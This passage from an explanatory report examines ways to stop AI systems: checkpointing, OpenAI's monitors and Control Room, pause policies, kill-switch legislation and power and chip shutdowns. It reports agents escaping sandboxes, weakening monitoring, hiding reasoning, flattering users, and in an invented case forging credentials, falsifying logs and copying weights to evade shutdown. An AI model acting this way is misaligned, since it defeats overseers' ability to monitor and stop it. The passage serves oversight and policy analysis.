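The total time lost to saving and repeated work is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2sM), where s is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. Foreman reports that the training run for Meta's Llama 3, which used about 16,000 chips, had a failure roughly every three hours. With that failure rate and Argonne's saving time of 23.6 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 23.6 × 10,800), or about 714 seconds (12 minutes). Saving and repeated work would each take up about 3.3% of the time. Saving every two minutes would take up about a fifth of the time.

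A sudden stop would then waste about 6 minutes of training and 1 minute of reloading. If the team saved only every four hours, the same stop would waste about two hours. On 1,000 chips rented at an assumed $2 an hour each, the lost time would cost about $230 in the first case and $4,000 in the second.

The interval also affects how willing an engineer should be to stop a run. Suppose that the loss looks odd late in the evening, and that stopping now would save 10 hours of useless training if something is wrong. By the threshold rule from the first section, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 7/(7 + 600), or about 1%, when checkpoints are 12 minutes apart. With four-hour checkpoints, the figure is about 17%. Frequent checkpoints therefore let engineers act on much weaker suspicions. (If the engineer has time to save just before stopping, the interval matters less,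 though a fresh checkpoint is no use if the model is already damaged.)

Those calculations assume that the last checkpoint is sound. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a run in which a saving error left the latest checkpoint unreadable, and the team had to go back another 100 steps. Recovering from a fault that goes unnoticed for days also requires an old checkpoint, but saving one every 12 minutes would fill about 28 terabytes a day for Argonne's model. Most teams will want to delete most of these checkpoints, but they should keep a few from each stage of the run.

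A restart can go wrong without anyone noticing, for example if the software reloads the weights but loses its place in the data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a good check for this. Engineering problems broke the run into seven segments. Each new segment repeated some steps of the previous one, and the team compared hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. The run was active for 27.8 of its 29.5 days, a far better record than Meta's, but the model was far smaller.

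### Programs that watch the run

Foreman's team uses a "watchdog", a program that kills a run if its log goes too long without a new entry. On a Friday evening in May 2026, a run at Argonne completed its 37th step and then froze without an error message. The watchdog stopped it after 30 minutes without a log entry. Other software identified a machine as the likely cause, replaced it with a spare and restarted the run within four seconds, without human intervention.

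Automatic restarts need a limit, because a run with a mistake in its settings will fail every time. The Argonne software stops retrying after two attempts that don't complete a single step.

A watchdog like this detects only a lack of progress. It would have missed the fault in the reversed-reward run of 2019, because the log would have kept growing all night while the model learned to write explicit text. Detecting that kind of fault requires something that can interpret the log and the model's output.

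AI agents now do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at different research tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

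The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is fair if the agent is an assistant, but failing about one task in five is a lot if nobody else is watching the run. The 79% figure also doesn't distinguish between errors with very different consequences. An agent might wake an engineer over a harmless fluctuation, or it might report a diverging run as healthy, which could waste a night's computing.

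According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still decide whether to pause or deploy a system. But an agent that summarises a run for them influences that decision by choosing what to mention.

### A stop that the model can't switch off

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of the models escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, while classifiers examine its internal state. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing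 cost of the work it covers.

A flagged process stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The Toyota line similarly stops unless a team leader responds in time. The 2019 training run continued while everyone slept, but under the new rule an unanswered alert would stop such a run overnight.

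The order to stop goes through a separate system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. It works as follows, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report:

1. A monitor decides that a job should stop and sends its identification number to Control Room.
2. A job needs permission each time it asks a model to produce more output. At the next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still allowed to continue.
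3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI wants to make it immediate, but most of the delay comes from people, as with the robot arm in an earlier section. The 30 minutes allowed for a human decision are about fifty times as long as the stop itself, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

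Control Room is fail-safe in the railway sense. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service is working again. An ordinary fault in this one system could therefore stop every job involving OpenAI's most advanced models. That would be very disruptive, but the company would mostly lose research time, and if the software allowed requests during a failure, an agent could defeat the stop control by crashing it.

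That concern is plausible, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A stop should not depend on the system it stops. Control Room largely meets this requirement because it operates outside the model and can refuse output without the model's cooperation. The monitors are more vulnerable because they rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that monitoring this reasoning can lead a model to hide its intentions. A model that did so could keep the monitors from raising an alarm, even though it couldn't block the stop.

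One remedy is to use signs that don't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning, such as whether it has connected to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, models train without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

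### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode within a week of withdrawing the update.

Before the release, OpenAI had run its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old version, and the users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no test that measured flattery.

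The company then relied on the measurements despite the testers' unease and released the update, and it later called this the wrong decision. The company wrote only that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell who had the authority to hold back the release, or whether any of the testers did.

The user trial could not have settled the matter, because people often enjoy flattery and a model could score better by flattering them more. OpenAI had seen something similar in 2019, when labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences. In the 2025 update, the training probably contributed to the problem. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

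A delay would have done little harm, because the old version was working and another week of testing would only have postponed some improvements. Under the threshold rule, waiting would therefore have been the right choice even if the testers' vague impression had only a modest chance of being right. Precise measurements can miss a problem, and OpenAI had none that contradicted the testers on this point.

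The withdrawal went fairly quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable. Late that night, it changes the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
| Monday 28 April | It begins returning users to the previous version. |
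| Tuesday 29 April | The return is complete, after about 24 hours. |

OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own computers. The previous version was a good safe state to return to, and changing the instructions reduced the harm while OpenAI prepared the full rollback. The company spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable. Even so, the faulty model had been available to hundreds of millions of people for about four days, and nobody could take back the advice it had given them.

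Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and to have volunteers try an update before its general release.

The promise to act on impressions is probably the most useful of these, since a flattery test catches only flattery and the next fault may be different. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will block a release. A tester who does so delays many colleagues' work and, even if the decision is right, may never be able to show what it prevented. A company could make objecting easier by recording each objection and requiring a named manager to answer it in writing before the release goes ahead.

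### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tried to specify in advance which abilities would require the company to stop a training run or release, even if the model behaved well.

The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed the models it had at the time on level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

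Each level had two sets of safeguards. One set, mainly security against theft, had to be in place before Anthropic could continue training or even store a model of that level. The other, which included protection against misuse, had to be in place before release. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying the release if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, and to waiting until they were.

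Because a model could cross a threshold in the middle of a run, Anthropic promised to test it each time the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods, had increased fourfold. It set the test thresholds below the level it was worried about to leave a margin, much as a light curtain is placed far enough from a robot for the arm to stop in time.

The test results were not always clear. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons. The report also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A pause condition that depends on test results might then not be triggered when it should be.

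In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals. It also separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It said it would still delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

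Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. It also argued that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not put the strongest security measures in place without government help.

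The argument about competition is that a pause by one company prevents less harm, so under the threshold rule the company needs stronger evidence before stopping. This is persuasive for dangers that any developer's model would create. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, a company achieves little by withholding its own. The argument is much weaker for harm that a company's own model causes during training. A pause by OpenAI could have prevented its models from breaking into Hugging Face, whatever its rivals were doing.

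The argument about testing can also support the opposite conclusion. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it could treat the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic followed similar reasoning with Claude Opus 4, when it added safeguards without proof that they were needed. However, adding safeguards costs a company much less than halting its training.

In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to be the first to build it. The organizers cite the February revision among their reasons. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

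The revision shows a weakness in Anthropic's original promise, although the number of signatures doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to rewrite it. The policy had rules for changing its terms, including approval by the board, but nobody outside the company could require it to keep those terms. The remaining remedies are a legal order or an agreement under which competitors stop together. Such an agreement would also answer Anthropic's main objection.

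### OpenAI's framework and its pause in 2026

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such measures were voluntary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still ties development and release to capability thresholds. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it, and work must stop until they are in place.

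In April 2025, before its promise had been seriously tested, OpenAI added an exception to the framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was doing so and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that gave models in training a place to run code. It later restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its systems and tested them by trying to break in. In August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

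On 7 August, tests suggested that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before, on 1 September.

Some work on Astra continued in August, but OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments on models of its class fell by 59.2%. By November, a version of Astra was OpenAI's flagship public model. The Critical rating had led to stricter conditions and a delay of a few months at most. This is how the framework is meant to work if the safeguards are good enough, but outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgment that they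 were.

Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as the safeguards described in a 186-page risk report held. So OpenAI, which had a written threshold, paused some of its training that month, while Anthropic, which had dropped its promise, did not. This is weak evidence that written thresholds work, because OpenAI had also just had a serious accident, which would have pushed any company towards a pause.

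Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Two weeks may be longer than necessary or far too short, and a company that has announced a restart date will feel pressure to keep to it. A standard avoids this problem only if someone other than the team waiting to restart decides whether the company has met it.

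OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. When the evidence is unclear, a company would then have to wait until somebody had argued convincingly that training was safe, whereas a capability threshold lets it continue until a test shows danger. OpenAI describes this as a long-term aim, and admits that the argument will be hard to make rigorous for models whose behaviour changes as they become more capable.

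Pausing one model also frees a company's computers for others. In the week when Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, OpenAI increased the computing power for its other models by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

This makes a pause less disruptive, so a company should be more willing to order one. But it also means that pausing a single model does little to slow the company's research as a whole. Pausing one model may be enough if the danger lies in that model's abilities, but if it lies in the training environment, as it did in July, the stop has to cover every model that uses that environment.

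## Shutdown ordered by government: legal powers and data centre electricity

A company can't rewrite a government shutdown order the way it can rewrite its own promise to pause. The government needs a law that allows it to give the order, and someone then has to carry it out on the machines.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department resorted to export controls to cut off Anthropic's newest models temporarily, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The concern was the models' hacking abilities. Congressman Ted Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. Lawmakers have since proposed more direct powers, but none of the American proposals had become law by early December.

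### Two early attempts to require an off switch

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which came close to becoming law in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant halting the training run, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them, so copies that other people had downloaded didn't count. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, so the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

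Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to LAist, he argued that it would curtail innovation. He also objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives a stop button to the people who use a system, rather than to a government. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, but a separate article lets the European Commission require the model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

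Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2027 for most systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products with their own safety rules.

### What Homeland Security could order

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

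The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The "switch" is a set of technical processes, not a physical device, according to DW. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down (throttling), disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

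The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
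- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting at its own weights without permission.

None of these counts during structured testing. The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it is open to dispute whether it covers a model that breaks out of a test.

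The Secretary would work through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's records and its weights, which investigators may need to work out what happened. It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check that it had.

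A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

This control has several weaknesses. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too slow for a government-ordered emergency stop. The bill sets no condition for lifting an order. It requires a company to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't explicitly require anyone to test it, and a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovery. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch didn't work, and avoid a penalty by repairing it three weeks later.

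The penalty for ignoring an order would be up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to refuse. A company earning $100 million a day might prefer to pay, but the department could also ask the attorney general to take it to court.

The bill was still in committee in early December. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

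### California tries again

After a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes his change of mind as a response to growing public alarm.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law and assess whether they were feasible and likely to work. One option was a kill switch for the most advanced models, which the order did not itself create. An independent organisation would continually verify that the switch worked.

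The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes requiring companies to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

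These proposals fix some of the federal bill's weaknesses. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down, and would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours, which is still long for an emergency but much better than the 15 days allowed under California's current law.

Verification depends on how reliable the auditors are. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so they can keep working with them. The report suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them.

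A California law could apply to much of the industry, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the executive order. But the report is only a set of recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The six-rung ladder

Suppose that one of these proposals passes and an official orders a shutdown. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examine how anyone would carry it out. They complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Their ladder of responses runs from the most precise to the bluntest:

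| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company deploying it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching carefully enough. |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about. |
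| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines that the developer doesn't control. |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time. |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges, data centre landlords | Many private companies have to act, and missing one connection is enough to fail. The legal powers are unsuitable or untested. |
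| 6 | Cut the electricity from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad. |

Some of the early steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in testing may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

The rungs are not independent safeguards, because a capable system could cause several of them to fail by falsifying the monitoring data, deceiving the people who might order a stop, or compromising the computers that would carry out the order. If each of the first five rungs had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. If a system made all five fail in 1% of emergencies, they would fail together at least 1,000 times as often.

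Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. It creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on.

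The AI Kill Switch Act would do little here. The developer might well be large enough for the department to order a shutdown, but it couldn't carry out the order. The firm could switch off its own agent, but it probably earns far less than $500 million from the agent, so the Act wouldn't cover the firm unless the department widened the definition. The department would have to rely on the firm's cooperation or find another legal route to the data centre.

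### Why cutting the power may not work

If the firm and the data centre refused to act, officials might try to cut off the data centre's electricity, but US law gives them almost no quick way to do so. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

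A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An agent with access to the weights could copy them elsewhere in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to stop an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Researchers have identified five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding an AI agent's hardware, legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power. In two recent events, on-site power supplies kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

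When the grid fails, a data centre's batteries generally take over at once and carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start up. The generators can often run for a day or two on fuel stored at the site, and indefinitely if tankers keep delivering more. Some large data centres also have their own gas turbines and depend much less on the grid.

The switch to backup power happens automatically and on a large scale. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres, together drawing some 1,500 megawatts, to move to backup power at almost the same time. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Officials did this because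 they expected the computers to keep running.

Factory robots are designed to stop when their power is cut, but data centre designers have worked for decades to keep servers running through a power cut. To switch off the machines, officials would have to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries as well as cut the grid supply, which means entering the site or getting the operator to help. With that access or help, it would be simpler to shut down only the relevant servers.

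Colgan and colleagues therefore consider grid disconnection a weak backstop at best, and think the courts are the realistic way to compel an unwilling company. Cutting power makes most sense for a moderately dangerous system running on known hardware. In a worse emergency, officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles, but they would still have to deal with the data centre's backup generators.

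### Finding the machines

A shutdown order, however fast and legally sound, is useless unless officials know which building to send it to. Training sites are comparatively easy to find because they use so much electricity. A site with 100,000 chips might draw 140 megawatts, including cooling. A load that large needs a major grid connection and leaves a long record of permits.

Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with a trillion weights might fit in the memory of a single server with eight advanced chips, drawing about 10 kilowatts, which is too little for a utility to notice. One server could handle only a small share of a commercial service's users, but a rogue agent may not need many copies. Colgan and colleagues argue more generally that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could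 have produced it.

Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). If officials shut down one site, the service may automatically send its work to another. This keeps the service running when a data centre floods, but it means that a shutdown has to reach every site at nearly the same time.

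A developer that runs its own model can shut it down through software, without knowing where every machine is. This is the main reason to prefer a shutdown by the developer, provided the developer still controls all the copies.

### Off-switches built into chips

Another approach is to put the control in the chips themselves. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed versions of this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One design uses licences that expire:

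1. The manufacturer builds a tamper-resistant module into each chip.
2. A licensing authority issues a digitally signed licence that lets the chip run for a fixed time or perform a fixed amount of calculation.
3. The module checks the signature. If the licence is genuine, the chip runs normally.
4. If the licence expires and no new one arrives, the module slows the chip down or stops it.

The authority can stop a chip without contacting it, by refusing to renew its licence. The chip would stop even if an agent cut every network connection. The enabling switch on a robot's teach pendant works in much the same way, since the arm moves only while someone holds the switch.

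The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. With a 30-day licence, the authority would wait 15 days on average for a given chip to stop, which is too slow for an emergency. With a one-hour licence, the average wait falls to 30 minutes, but a failure of the licensing service lasting more than an hour would stop every chip that depends on it, including those used by hospitals and banks.

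The module also can't identify a dangerous program by itself, so the authority would have to know which chips were running the agent or stop many others as well. The millions of chips already in data centres don't have the module, so this control would take years to cover most of the world's computing power. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location, which could help officials find machines but wouldn't stop them.

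Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, objects strongly to built-in off-switches. In an August 2025 company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such switches would create a single point of failure and give hackers and hostile governments a way in. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the scheme.

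Foreign buyers have a related worry. Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A government that suspects Washington can switch off its data centres has good reason to buy chips elsewhere, and the licensing authority would have no control over those chips.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the security risk is real. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to a rogue system, and someone who disabled the licensing service could shut down a large part of the economy. Designers could reduce the risk from a stolen key by publishing the design for outside inspection and requiring several organisations to sign each licence. But requiring several signers would make a malicious shutdown easier, because an attacker would need to disable only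 one of them. The risks of short licences currently seem to outweigh their benefits for emergency use, though longer licences might still be useful for less urgent tasks, such as enforcing export rules.

### Trigger, scope and authority

Even if a shutdown switch worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide when to use it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, written with Lisa Klaassen for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act supports much of this criticism.

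The trigger is too broad because a system that alters a safety restriction without permission meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, even if the change is trivial and an engineer reverses it in a minute. It is also too narrow because the Secretary can't issue an emergency order until an incident has occurred. A credible risk isn't enough, although Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill lists credible risk only among the conditions for the graduated measures that companies may have to build.

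The bill might not have applied to one of its sponsors' own examples, the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department blocked in June. The office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as a response to those models, but by its account the concern was how well they could hack, not anything they had done on their own. A dangerous ability is not a covered incident, so Homeland Security might have had to rely on export law again.

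The bill's scope is also uncertain. It applies to technology that a company makes available to others, so a model used only inside the company seems to fall outside it, even though serious accidents can happen before release, as happened at OpenAI. The bill also doesn't make clear whether a company that shuts down a model must try to stop versions that its customers have modified and run themselves.

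The Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee, would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the first appeal. A Secretary could use an ambiguous incident to punish a company that had annoyed the president. A court might eventually overturn the order, but customers could have moved to a competitor by then. Requiring a judge's approval within, say, 72 hours would limit such abuse without delaying the initial stop.

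The sponsors mainly reply that the measures are graduated, so officials can match their response to the severity of the incident without having to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down. Lieu also argues that the government needs "clear authority and process". He has a point, because the Commerce Department's action shows that officials will use whatever law is available. A law written for this purpose, with an appeal and a report to Congress, protects a company better than an improvised use of export controls.

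Supporters of such laws deny that they would hold back the industry, comparing them to brakes, which let cars go faster. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, expects developers who can reliably stop their agents to win customers that other developers can't. That may be true of the duty to build a switch, but the argument is less convincing for the government's power to use it, because a hospital choosing an AI supplier won't be reassured to learn that an official in Washington could cut off the service.

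### Hospitals and other users

Harm to users is the most serious consequence of a needless shutdown, and it is growing. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is rapidly coming to depend on AI for its core functions, and that organisations are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that build their operations on a single model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch itself would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

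When a company turns off one model, the danger depends on who has come to rely on it. A hospital, for example, might use a model to summarise patients' records, check prescriptions and decide which scans a doctor should see first. If the model goes offline during a night shift, the staff have to do this work by hand, and they may be out of practice or too few. Cutting power to a shared data centre would be worse, because it would also stop every other tenant's systems.

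Under the threshold rule from the first section, officials can order a shutdown earlier, on weaker evidence, if users such as hospitals have a fallback. Suppose a warranted shutdown would prevent 40 units of harm, and a needless one would cause 10 because users have no fallback. Officials should then wait until the chance of real danger reaches 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If users could switch to another system and a needless shutdown caused only 1 unit of harm, the threshold would fall to 1/(1 + 40), or about 2.4%.

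The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the emergency, and a hospital with only one supplier has no other backup unless it arranges one. The bill does not require hospitals or other users to do so.

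It would also help if officials gave hospitals an hour to change systems before a model shuts down, much as regulators let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next landing when they grounded the 737 MAX. An hour's notice is reasonable if the model is merely faulty, but a model trying to avoid being stopped would need only 13 minutes to copy itself. The company could instead suspend the agent's own accounts at once and leave the hospitals connected for the hour, but only if it knew which accounts the agent was using.

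## Stopping research: clinical trials, moratoria and calls for an AI pause

People can shut down a system that already exists, or they can act earlier and stop the research that would produce it. Medicine has a routine procedure for stopping a single trial, and biologists have agreed to suspend whole lines of experiments. The heads of several AI companies now say that AI development should slow down too, but nobody has found a way to make them all slow down.

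### The committee that sees the results

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug and who is taking a placebo. This "blinding" keeps expectations from affecting the results, but it also makes it hard for doctors to notice that a drug is killing patients.

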